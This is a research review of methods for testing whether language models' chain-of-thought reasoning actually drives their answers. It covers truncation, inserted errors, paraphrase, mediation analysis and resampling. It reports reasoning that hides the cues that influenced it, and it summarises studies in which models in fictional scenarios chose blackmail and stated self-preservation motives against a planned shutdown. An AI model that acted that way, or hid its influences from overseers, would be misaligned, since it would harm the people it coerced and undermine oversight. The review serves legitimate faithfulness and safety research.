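In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three reasoning models after each sentence and made them answer. They left out runs in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. In most of the remaining runs, confidence in the final answer jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Depending on the dataset, the boundary often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for gemma-4-26B and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

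They then tested gpt-oss-20b on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by altering numbers on either side of the boundary. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they changed 20% of those after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. When they changed half of the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

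Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. Truncation shows that the model could reach the same answer without this text. But changing half of the numbers in it altered 28% of the answers, so the text can affect the answer. Some of the text also rechecks the answer. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but the same check might have changed it on a run that contained a mistake.

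The before-and-after comparison also changes more than the position of the errors. The researchers deleted everything after the boundary when they corrupted the earlier text, so the model could not recover the right numbers from the later text, but they left the earlier text intact when they corrupted the later text.

Truncating a model's reasoning can lower its accuracy more than removing the reasoning entirely. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that a Gemini model solved 67% of AIME problems with no reasoning but only 17% with truncated reasoning. In a comparison of only truncated and full reasoning, the low score would have looked like evidence that the missing steps were essential. Some of the drop evidently came from the unfinished text, so a truncation test also needs a condition with no reasoning.

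A model that answers correctly from partial reasoning hasn't necessarily ignored the text. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), accuracy on school maths rose well before the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, while accuracy on AIME problems usually stayed low until late in the reasoning. On the easier problems, the models may have used the early steps and then worked out the rest internally.

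### One inserted error, three outcomes

If answers change more often after an edit than in a suitable control, the text affected the answers in that setting. However, this doesn't show that the model used the original step in the original run.

Suppose a school hires 6 buses with 45 seats each, and 28 seats stay empty. A model writes "6 × 45 = 270" and then "270 − 28 = 242". The experimenter changes 270 to 290, deletes the second line and lets the model continue.

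| What the model does | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the error: "290 − 28 = 262" | The model used the altered number | Whether it relied on the written 270 in the original run |
| Corrects it openly: "Wait, 6 × 45 is 270", then 242 | The model noticed the conflict, and the edit changed what it wrote | Whether the final answer depends on the newly written 270 |
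| Answers 242 without comment | The altered line, read literally, did not determine the answer | Whether the model uses this line when it is correct |

In the first case, the model may also have calculated 270 internally. In the original run, the internal and written results agreed, so either could have produced 242. When the edit makes them disagree, the model follows the written result, but this doesn't show which one it needed when they agreed.

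In the second case, a test that counted only final answers would record no effect, even though the edit had changed the reasoning and the new text may have determined the answer. To test whether it did, the experimenter could change 270 again, this time in the correction, and make the model answer immediately.

The third case is the best evidence of a mismatch between text and computation, because 290 − 28 is not 242. The model may have recalculated the number of seats from the question, or it may have treated 290 as a typing error. Either way, the edited reasoning does not accurately describe how the model reached 242. The original reasoning could still be accurate, since a model might use a written result when it looks right and recalculate when it looks wrong.

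One of Swaroop and colleagues' examples has a similar problem. The question was whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. Replacing any of the model's four reasoning steps left the probability of its answer unchanged, and they suggest that the answer was predetermined. But the question included the information that funerals are sombre and typically don't involve dancing, so the model could have written the same argument again after each edit and relied on the new version.

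### Reactions to unnatural text

An edited passage differs from the original in more than its meaning. It may contradict the question, break the style of the surrounding text or include something the model would never have written, and any of these may affect the model's answer.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All three models recovered from the errors more often when the researchers also replaced ten non-numerical characters earlier in the text with random ones, which left the logic unchanged. The models also recovered more often when the error changed a number by 101 than when it changed it by 1. A low rate of changed answers may therefore mean that the edits were easy to spot.

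Models can express doubt even after a correct edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted a correct step written by another model into a solution by a distilled reasoning model. A distilled reasoning model is a smaller model trained on the reasoning of a larger one. The distilled model continued with "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. Across their experiments, expressions of doubt rose after both harmless and misleading insertions, but rose more after misleading ones.

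Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When an outside model rewrote the reasoning in a more assertive style, the share of sentences expressing doubt in the continuation fell from a baseline of 15% to about 8%. Of the seven edits, this one reduced accuracy most consistently. When the researchers paraphrased only the first tenth of the reasoning, four of five models then wrote about 60% less.

Paraphrasing a model's reasoning could lower its accuracy even if the wording hides no information, because the style of a passage can affect how carefully the model continues. This complicates the original paraphrase test, in which Lanham and colleagues reasoned that a drop in accuracy would point to information hidden in the wording. A paraphrase test therefore needs to preserve expressions of uncertainty, or at least measure how they change.

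Unnatural edits can also make the reasoning look less influential than it is. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone, and inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences that the model itself had generated at that point had the largest effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other models had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. The model's own sentences from a different context also had almost no effect, which suggests that an insertion has to fit the surrounding argument, not just the model's style.

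An edit can also lower accuracy without introducing an error. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models partial solutions to school maths problems. In some, they changed the units but kept the mathematics correct, such as by giving a jogging time as 14,400 seconds when the question called for hours. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy. The edits affected the models' answers, but this doesn't show that the models had relied on the original units.

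### How often models follow or correct errors

In the same study, a false equation such as 3 + 4 = 8 reduced small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, while larger models were much more resistant. Irrelevant extra steps reduced accuracy by at most 6%. The partial solutions came from the dataset rather than from the models, so these results show how models handle supplied reasoning but not how they use their own.

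Von Recum and colleagues edited the written reasoning of nine open-weight reasoning models. They made seven kinds of edit at five points and sampled eight continuations after each edit. They counted a model as having recovered if at least five of the eight continuations were correct. Most models recovered almost every time. When the edit came 30% of the way through, QwQ-32B recovered 99% of the time and the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recovered 65% of the time. Every model had already solved all the problems, which probably made recovery easier.

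Edits could still affect the reasoning when a model recovered from them. Replacing a step with an unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia made QwQ-32B's reasoning 167% longer on average, an increase that cannot be seen from the answers alone.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model corrected an error openly or silently. Yee and colleagues read the transcripts to separate the two. Larger errors led GPT-4 to make more open corrections and fewer silent ones, but in Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 they mainly increased silent corrections. The same edit can therefore make one model's reasoning look more faithful and another's less.

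Silent corrections may be less common when nobody has edited the text. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for them in ordinary reasoning and found evidence of them only in cases where the model had probably seen the problem in training. This is a reason not to treat the rate after an edit as an estimate of the rate in unedited reasoning, though it doesn't prove that silent corrections never happen there.

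*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) inserted steps into models' reasoning that relabelled the answer options or corrupted the chosen one. A model passed if it openly rejected the step and kept its conclusion, or accepted the step and changed its conclusion to match. On graduate-level science questions, the six models' average pass rates ranged from 46% to 58%. QwQ-32B passed 40% of the relabelling tests when the false labels appeared as ordinary reasoning, but 69% when they appeared as a revision of earlier reasoning.

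In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) placed flawed arguments at the start of the reasoning of 12 open-weight models and judged 49.7% of the outputs unfaithful. An output passed if it was coherent and either its reasoning or its answer reached a different conclusion from before. A model that openly rejected the flawed argument and returned to its original conclusion therefore failed, although Xiong and colleagues would pass it. Most failures occurred because the model changed position without explaining why. But the overall rate counts both kinds of failure, and the low scores in mathematics (28%, compared with 70% for legal questions) may partly reflect models that recognised and rejected bad arguments.

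Closed models are harder to test this way because, as Han and colleagues explain, some providers use checks that make it difficult to edit a model's private reasoning. When the researchers put the altered reasoning in the conversation instead, the models often treated it as coming from the user. This test may therefore measure how much a model relies on what the user says rather than how it uses its own reasoning.

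### A corruption test on eleven closed models

Saffarini, in *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Each model was tested on 30 problems with four types of corruption each, for a total of 1,320 trials. In every trial, the model had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch. The overall faithfulness score was 56.1%. The newest large models scored 67% to 69%, and the smallest models scored 35% to 42%.

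Requiring two answers makes the conflict explicit, but it also changes what the test measures. A model told to follow some reasoning can do so even if it would have ignored that reasoning when answering normally. The higher scores of newer models may therefore show that they are better at working out what a text implies. The scores are weaker evidence that these models rely more on their own reasoning.

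Saffarini also tested whether the models would notice an error in a corrupted solution. They did so in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without. These rates are surprisingly low given that, in von Recum and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 correctly located the first error in 91% of multi-step arithmetic problems and GPT-4 in 44%. The models and problems differ, but the gap suggests that Saffarini's rates depend heavily on how the test elicits a report of the error. Apparent detection rose above 95% when the solution used labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", because the task had become one of matching text.

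### Influence without disclosure

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined truncation with the cue test. It used commonsense, law-exam and science questions, and compared each model's answer before any reasoning with its answer afterwards. Distilled reasoning models changed their answer in 65% of cases, ordinary assistant models in 25%, and models trained directly to reason in 24%. The distilled models also tended to be less certain of their initial answers, which gave the reasoning more opportunity to affect the final ones.

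QwQ-32B's confidence often shifted during the reasoning, even when the model ended with the answer it had started with. Lewis-Lim and colleagues point out that a model might consider alternatives and then return to its first choice, which a comparison of the first and last answers would miss.

They then added cues to the prompts, such as a professor's opinion, and selected cases where the model had switched to the cued answer. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, confidence in that answer rose during the reasoning, although the reasoning never acknowledged the cue. On science questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning did acknowledge the cue, but its confidence started high and stayed fairly flat.

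The first model's reasoning would therefore do better on a truncation test, and the second's on a disclosure test. These results are compatible because the truncation test measures how the text affects the answer, while the disclosure test measures what the text reveals.

However, the rising curve does not show how much of the cue's effect came through the reasoning. The cue stayed in the prompt wherever the researchers cut the text, so the model could still use it directly.

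## Separating the prompt's direct effect from the effect carried by the reasoning

To separate a cue's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning, an experimenter has to vary the prompt and the reasoning independently. Mediation analysis does this by pairing the prompt that contains the cue with the reasoning the model wrote without the cue, and vice versa.

### Crossing prompts with reasoning

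Let x be an ordinary prompt and x_h the same prompt with a cue, or hint. Let c be the reasoning the model writes for x, and c_h the reasoning it writes for x_h. The experimenter saves both pieces of reasoning, pastes each one after each prompt as though the model had just written it there, and makes the model answer immediately. This gives four values of p(prompt, reasoning), the probability of the cued answer for that combination.

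Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), gave the definitions that most of these studies use:

Total effect = p(x_h, c_h) − p(x, c)

Natural direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Natural indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the cue to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the cue out of the prompt while using the reasoning the model wrote with the cue present.

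Pearl explains the word "natural" with the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may itself affect their recovery. The controlled direct effect is the difference in recovery between treatment and no treatment when every patient takes the same fixed dose of aspirin. The natural direct effect is that difference when each patient takes whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug. The natural effect is hard to measure in medicine because researchers can rarely test the same patient both with and without treatment.

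With a language model, an experimenter can run both prompts, keep both pieces of reasoning and paste either one after either prompt. The model's answer depends only on the text in front of it and on random sampling, so there is no equivalent of a patient's general health, which might affect both aspirin use and recovery. However, the model writes different reasoning on different runs, so each of the four values should be an average over many samples. A single pair of texts gives only the effect of swapping those two texts.

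### When the two effects do not add up

Suppose the four combinations give these probabilities of the cued answer:

| | Reasoning from the uncued prompt (c) | Reasoning from the cued prompt (c_h) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the cue (x) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the cue (x_h) | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30, which leaves 0.30 unexplained. That part appears only when the cue and the reasoning it produced are both present:

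0.90 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.30

Epidemiologists call this mediated interaction. It could arise if the reasoning made the cued option look plausible but did not decide the answer, and a professor's opinion in the prompt then led the model to choose that option. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) say that analysts often treat it as a nuisance, although it can be informative.

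The interaction makes it ambiguous how much of the cue's effect the reasoning carried. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 0.30 / 0.80, or 37.5%. But if the experimenter starts from the cued prompt and replaces c_h with c, the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, a drop of 0.60, or 75% of the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls these two measures the pure and total natural indirect effects. Both are legitimate, but only the total indirect effect attributes the interaction to the reasoning. The direct share is ambiguous in the same way, at 25% or 62.5%. Pearl showed that the total effect always equals the pure effect of one route plus the total effect of the other, which here means 0.30 + 0.50 or 0.20 + 0.60.

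In an extreme case, the whole effect comes from interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein, and the drug and protein fight a disease only in combination. The drug works even though its direct and indirect effects are both zero.

The interaction can also be negative, when either route alone is enough to produce most of the effect. If the table's top row were 0.10 and 0.80 and its bottom row were 0.85 and 0.90, the reasoning would carry 87.5% of the effect by the pure definition and 6% by the total one. Readers therefore learn little from a single percentage unless the paper also reports the four probabilities.

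### An early application to language models

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, were among the first to use mediation analysis on chains of thought. They changed the question rather than adding a cue. For example, they turned "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into a question about Neptune, which reverses the answer. Their indirect effect was the drop in accuracy when they paired the original question with reasoning about the altered one. To measure the direct effect, they altered the question and kept the original reasoning.

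On school maths problems, swapping the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points and GPT-4's by 21. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts, it lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 15 points and GPT-4's by 40. GPT-4's maths result is hard to interpret as an indirect effect because Paul and colleagues found that the model often treated the swapped steps as mistakes and wrote correct ones, so the experiment had not held the reasoning fixed.

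They also found that the indirect effect shrank as maths problems needed more steps. For LLaMA-3-70B, it fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step problems. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful. But accuracy can't fall by more than its starting value, which is usually lower on longer problems, so some of the decline may be an artefact of the measure.

For smaller models, which often wrote poor reasoning, Paul and colleagues used reasoning written by GPT-4 and reported a "controlled indirect effect". Pearl's framework has no such quantity, because fixing the mediator at a chosen value cannot remove the direct effect. They measured the effect of another model's text, which can differ greatly from the effect of a model's own. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by 15 points when the swapped reasoning was its own and by less than 3 when it was GPT-4's.

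The same paper introduced FRODO, a training method that uses one small model to write reasoning and another to answer from it. The training rewards the answering model for giving a wrong answer when the reasoning supports one. With a 3-billion-parameter model, FRODO raised the controlled indirect effect on StrategyQA from 32 points to 40. The gain shows that training can make a model follow supplied reasoning more closely. Paul and colleagues say their measure does not evaluate a model's real internal reasoning.

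### Cues that act through reasoning without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava applied mediation analysis to explanations that never mention the cue. They tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on science and general-knowledge questions. With the professor cue, the confidence interval for the indirect effect excluded zero for every model on every set of questions. Reasoning that never mentioned the cue therefore affected the answer even when the cue was absent from the prompt.

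One question was what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a cue, the model wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed". With a metadata tag that pointed to "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. It didn't mention the tag, so a reader would see a bad argument without learning what had prompted it. The same argument could lead a model to answer "open" even without the tag.

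Which effect was larger depended on the cue. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata tags and smaller for black squares. For the professor cue, the direct effect was larger for gemma-3-4b-it on two of the three sets of questions, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two of the three. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a metadata tag reveals the answer, so the model can write reasoning to fit it, whereas the squares are subtle enough to act through the reasoning.

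Another of their tests is consistent with this. They replaced each entire silent explanation with three dots and left the cue in the prompt. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, this changed 19% of gemma's answers when the cue was a metadata tag and 49% when it was black squares. So with the tag, the prompt alone was usually enough to produce the same answer. The black-square figure is less certain because it rests on only 69 cases.

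Zaman and Srivastava later added two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, and report that their findings generalise to these.

The indirect effect can be positive even if the model doesn't use the argument in the reasoning. The reasoning about the electrical path ends by stating that the correct answer is "open", so a model given the whole text can copy that answer. Experimenters can avoid this by cutting the text off before the conclusion.

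Macar and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with a procedure they call transplant resampling. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong option, and kept 40 questions on which the opinion raised the chance of the model choosing that option by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the professor's option without mentioning the professor. They moved its first sentence to the prompt without the professor's opinion and had the model continue from there 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end.

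The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model chose the professor's option. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the cue slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their full set of reasoning texts, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the cue. The effect is more convincing than one from an immediate answer, because the model could keep reasoning after each transplant and so could correct a bad argument.

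The same procedure can show when a cue takes effect. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used it on 40 silent pieces of reasoning from the same model. Half came from prompts with a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and half from prompts that only asserted that the wrong option was correct. The chance of the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning with the fabricated claim, but only 72% of the way through with the bare assertion.

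The late rise may have little to do with the assertion, though. Suppose a cue has no effect, and the model chooses option B in one run out of ten with or without it. If an experimenter transplants the reasoning from one of the runs that chose B, the chance of B will still rise towards the end, because that reasoning leads to B regardless of the cue. Both studies used only questions on which the cue seemed to have an effect, but the curves still mix the cue's influence with whatever else led those runs to B. Zaman and Srivastava's estimates have a similar problem, since their silent explanations came from answers that had switched to the cued option.

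A suitable control would be reasoning that reached the same option without a cue. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no such matched control, so the late rise may partly reflect when the model would ordinarily commit to an answer. The difference between their two cues is harder to explain this way, because they selected both sets of reasoning in the same way.

### Combinations that would not occur naturally

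Crossing can produce text that the model would never write. If the reasoning includes "the professor suggests B" and the experimenter pastes it into a prompt with no professor, the model may treat the mention of a professor as a mistake. The pasted text also reintroduces the cue, so the "indirect" effect includes the effect of reading the professor's opinion. Reasoning that doesn't mention the cue mostly avoids both problems, which is one reason the method works best on it.

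Measuring the direct effect requires the model to read a cue and then continue from reasoning that ignores it. If a model almost always discusses an answer key when the prompt contains one, p(x_h, c) describes a situation that rarely arises. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the probability the model assigns to the pasted reasoning after its new prompt with the probability it assigns to reasoning it wrote for that prompt. If the pasted text is far less probable, a small effect may only mean that the model gave that text little weight.

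Even when the combinations of prompt and reasoning are realistic, an indirect effect shows that the reasoning text influenced the answer, but not that its stated meaning did. The answer might depend on how often the text names an option or how confident it sounds. To test whether the meaning matters, an experimenter needs to know which answer the text implies.

### Reasoning with a computable consequence

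*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate text into an answer. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer against a checklist, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In one run, the model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to false, kept the student's answer the same and asked for the grade again. The model gave 6, the grade that the edited checklist implies. This is much better evidence that the model used the checklist's content than an ordinary editing test would give, since that would show only that the grade had changed.

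Agreement before the edit would not have shown this, because a model can write correct intermediate results and still get its answer directly from the input. In another task, the model traces a program's variables line by line and then reports the output, which it could also work out from the code alone.

A trace and an answer can often agree even when the answer never depends on the trace. If a model gets 80% of traces right and, independently, 80% of outputs right directly from the code, the two will agree at least 64% of the time. As the model gets better at both, agreement will rise even if the answer still doesn't depend on the trace.

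Somov and colleagues tested 12 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The output of the largest, Qwen3-235B, matched its own program trace 74% of the time, but after an edit it matched the new trace only 17% of the time. The model's chemistry grades were consistent with its checklists 83% of the time both before and after the edit. The tasks probably differ because a capable model can work out a program's output from the code, whereas the grade depends on adding up the checklist.

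Their headline measure exaggerates the problem. It is the share of cases that are consistent before the edit but not after it, so it can never be negative. Qwen-3 8B was consistent on 63% of checklists before the edit and 71% after it, yet it has a "faithfulness gap" of 11 points. Comparing the before and after rates is more informative, and it gives strong evidence that models ignore edits to program traces but weak evidence that they ignore edits to checklists.

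Somov and colleagues corrected a model's structure when it was wrong and introduced an error when it was right. Models generally followed introduced errors more often than corrections, which the researchers interpret as an asymmetry in how models use the structures. But all the corrections were on items that the model had first got wrong, and these were probably harder. A right answer after a correction is also ambiguous, since the model could have reached it from the original input. An introduced error is the better test because the input and the structure then imply different answers.

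Models may also ignore an error introduced into the structure because they think it is a mistake. Somov and colleagues told models that someone might have altered the structure and that they should trust it anyway. With the strongest wording, Qwen-3 8B was consistent both before and after the edit in 63% of cases on checklists, up from 52%, but in 21% of cases on a fact-checking task, down from 31%.

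Giving the models a tool had a much larger effect. The model passed its structure to the tool, which applied the rule and returned the answer, and in most settings the gap fell below 3 points. Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, although for program traces they think the larger models had been bypassing the trace. We can't tell from this result which explanation is right, because the tool both applies the rule for the model and prevents it from writing an answer that ignores the structure.

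## Finding which reasoning step mattered

In a checklist or a program trace, a fixed rule determines which answer an edited step implies, but ordinary reasoning has no such rule and can run to more than a hundred sentences. To find which sentences mattered, researchers intervene on one at a time and measure how much the answer changes. There are four main ways to do this, and a sentence can score high on one and low on another.

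| Method | Treatment of the step | Treatment of the later text | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove it | Usually keep it | The remaining text does not lead the model to the same answer |
| Corruption | Change a number or a claim | Keep, delete or regenerate it | The answer responds to the altered content |
| Forced answer | Compare answers just before and just after the step | Leave it out | The step changed the answer the model would give on the spot |
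| Resampling | Let the model write something else instead | Regenerate it | Writing this step changed where the reasoning ended up |

### Resampling from each sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared forced answers with resampling. They chose ten hard maths problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect reasoning trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

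To measure a sentence's forced-answer importance, they cut the reasoning off just before and just after that sentence, made the model answer 100 times at each point, and compared the two distributions of answers.

Counterfactual importance takes more work. For a sentence S:

1. Keep the text up to and including S, and let the model finish 100 times.
2. Keep only the text before S, and let the model write a new sentence T and finish, again 100 times.
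3. Discard the runs from step 2 in which T means much the same as S, judged by a separate model that scores the similarity of two sentences.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets of runs:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T replaces S, T unlike S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If 80% of runs with sentence S end in "19" and 20% in "20", while runs without it split 30% to 70%, the importance of S is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. The measure is never negative, so a sentence that misleads the model can score as high as one that helps it.

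Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but plans and expressions of doubt had the highest counterfactual importance. A plan contains no result, so a model forced to answer right after writing one does little better than if it had answered just before. The calculation that follows changes the forced answer. But once the model had written the plan, it would probably have done that calculation anyway, so the plan scores higher under resampling.

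One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of resampled runs that ended correctly fell steadily. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share rose sharply. The forced answers did not show this rise, since the model had not yet converted anything.

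This ranking doesn't show that the results of calculations are unimportant. A similarity model treats "6 × 45 = 270" and "6 × 45 = 290" as nearly the same sentence, so step 3 would probably discard the runs in which the calculation came out differently. Counterfactual importance is therefore more informative about the direction of the reasoning than about whether the answer depends on a particular number. Corrupting the number is a better test of that dependence.

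Sampling noise is another concern, but it is unlikely to explain why plans scored higher than calculations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores are unreliable when fewer than about ten of the resampled sentences differ from the original. Noise tends to inflate this kind of divergence, and resampling produced different sentences less often for calculations than for plans, so noise should have raised the scores of calculations more. The same ranking also appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same ten problems.

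### When a removed idea comes back

Macar and colleagues argue that a single piece of reasoning is inadequate evidence of what influenced a model's answer, because it is one of many the model might have written for the same prompt. In one of their experiments, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points.

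Resampling a sentence once may not remove its content, because the model can write the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again from wherever the idea reappears, and count the rounds until it no longer does. They call this count resilience. They measure the sentence's importance using only runs in which the idea does not reappear.

They applied this to four models in the blackmail scenario, using 20 pieces of reasoning from each model, all of which ended in blackmail. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their absence hardly changed what the models did (the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Ordinary counterfactual importance had shown little difference between the types of sentence.

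The result for plans follows partly from the measure, which selects runs by what the model went on to write. A run that never mentions a threatening email is unlikely to end with one. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because the selection does not force those runs to end in blackmail. It suggests that the models did not need to state the motive in order to blackmail. They may still have had it, since the prompt included the planned shutdown in every run. Macar and colleagues do not treat their null finding as definitive.

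They also found that the advantage of natural replacements depends on the task. In the blackmail scenario, 25% of handwritten insertions had no effect on the text that immediately followed, compared with 11% of sentences the model had generated at that point. On maths problems the order reversed, with 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of generated sentences having no effect.

### Effects on later steps

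A step can change what the model writes next without changing its answer. To measure this effect, Bogdan and colleagues take the chance that a later sentence, or one like it, appears when the earlier sentence is present, and subtract the chance that it appears when the model has replaced the earlier sentence with something different.

In one problem, a model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model calculated 187 − 98 = 89. Writing this line raised the chance that it would write "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points, and also made several later checks more likely. The reasoning still ended in a wrong answer (the correct one is 90). A test that measured only the answer could have missed these effects.

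Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 runs for each of 144 sentences, a single piece of reasoning needs 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AttriCoT that uses less compute. It deletes one sentence at a time and measures how much less probable the original wording of each later sentence becomes. One run of the model per deletion covers all the later sentences. A linear model then scores each sentence's effect on each later one.

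The method measures something narrower than resampling. Even if deleting sentence 3 makes the original sentence 7 improbable, the model might still make the same point in other words. Wei and colleagues call these effects local because they concern one fixed text, not the range of texts the model could have produced.

### Two steps that can each do the job

All of these methods measure the effect of one step, but the answer may not depend on any single step. Suppose a question asks whether 87 is prime, and the model can't tell without reasoning. It writes "87 = 3 × 29" and "8 + 7 = 15, so 87 is a multiple of 3". Either step is enough for it to answer "not prime", so deleting just one doesn't change the answer, but deleting both does.

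The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit in such cases. It adds the steps one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each step contributes when it arrives:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of steps, S ranges over all sets of steps that leave out step i, and v(S) is the probability of the original answer when only the steps in S are present. With A and B, whichever step is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each is added first in half of the orders, so each gets one half.

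| | Either step is enough | Both steps are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer with neither step | 0 | 0 |
| With one step | 1 | 0 |
| With both steps | 1 | 1 |
| Drop after deleting one step | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after deleting both steps | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each step | ½ | ½ |

When either of two steps is enough to produce the answer, deleting just one has no effect on the answer. The Shapley value credits both steps, but it gives them the same credit when the answer needs both. To tell these two cases apart, an evaluator has to report what happens with only one step and with neither. Calculating exact Shapley values also quickly becomes impractical, since 20 steps have about a million subsets.

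Deleting a few random pairs of sentences is unlikely to reveal two steps that substitute for each other. An enhanced version of AttriCoT adds as many two-sentence deletions as there are sentences. With 100 sentences, it tests 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, so any particular pair has about a 2% chance of being tested. Even when the sample includes the right pair, a linear model can't represent the substitution because it adds up each sentence's separate contribution.

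### Backup steps and actual causation

Deleting a step to see whether the answer changes is a version of the "but for" test in law. According to *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), the legal test is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury cases, and it holds that an act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred without the act. The test fails when two causes would each have produced the result alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. It also fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the result before a backup can.

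*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives the example of two fires approaching a house. Fire A burns the house down shortly before fire B would have. The house would have burned without fire A, so fire A fails the "but for" test, yet most people would call it the actual cause.

Their solution is to ask whether the result depends on the cause under some suitable contingency. If firefighters had reached the house after fire A arrived but before fire B did, the loss of the house would have depended on fire A. It is hard to decide which contingencies to allow, because the loss would also have depended on fire B if fire A had never started. Roughly, Halpern and Pearl allow only contingencies that do not change the active causal process. Halpern later simplified the rule so that other factors can be held fixed only at their actual values, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework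 for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses this version. Fire B did not actually burn the house. If we hold that fixed and remove fire A, the house survives, so fire A was a cause.

The same reasoning applies to a model with a backup argument. Suppose the model writes only "87 = 3 × 29" and answers "not prime". When an experimenter deletes this line and lets the model continue, it writes that the digits add up to 15 and reaches the same answer. The factorisation was not a cause by the "but for" test, although the model may well have used it in the original run. The original text contained no line about digits, so the experimenter should hold that fact fixed too, for instance by deleting the factorisation and demanding an immediate answer. If the answer changes, the factorisation was an actual cause.

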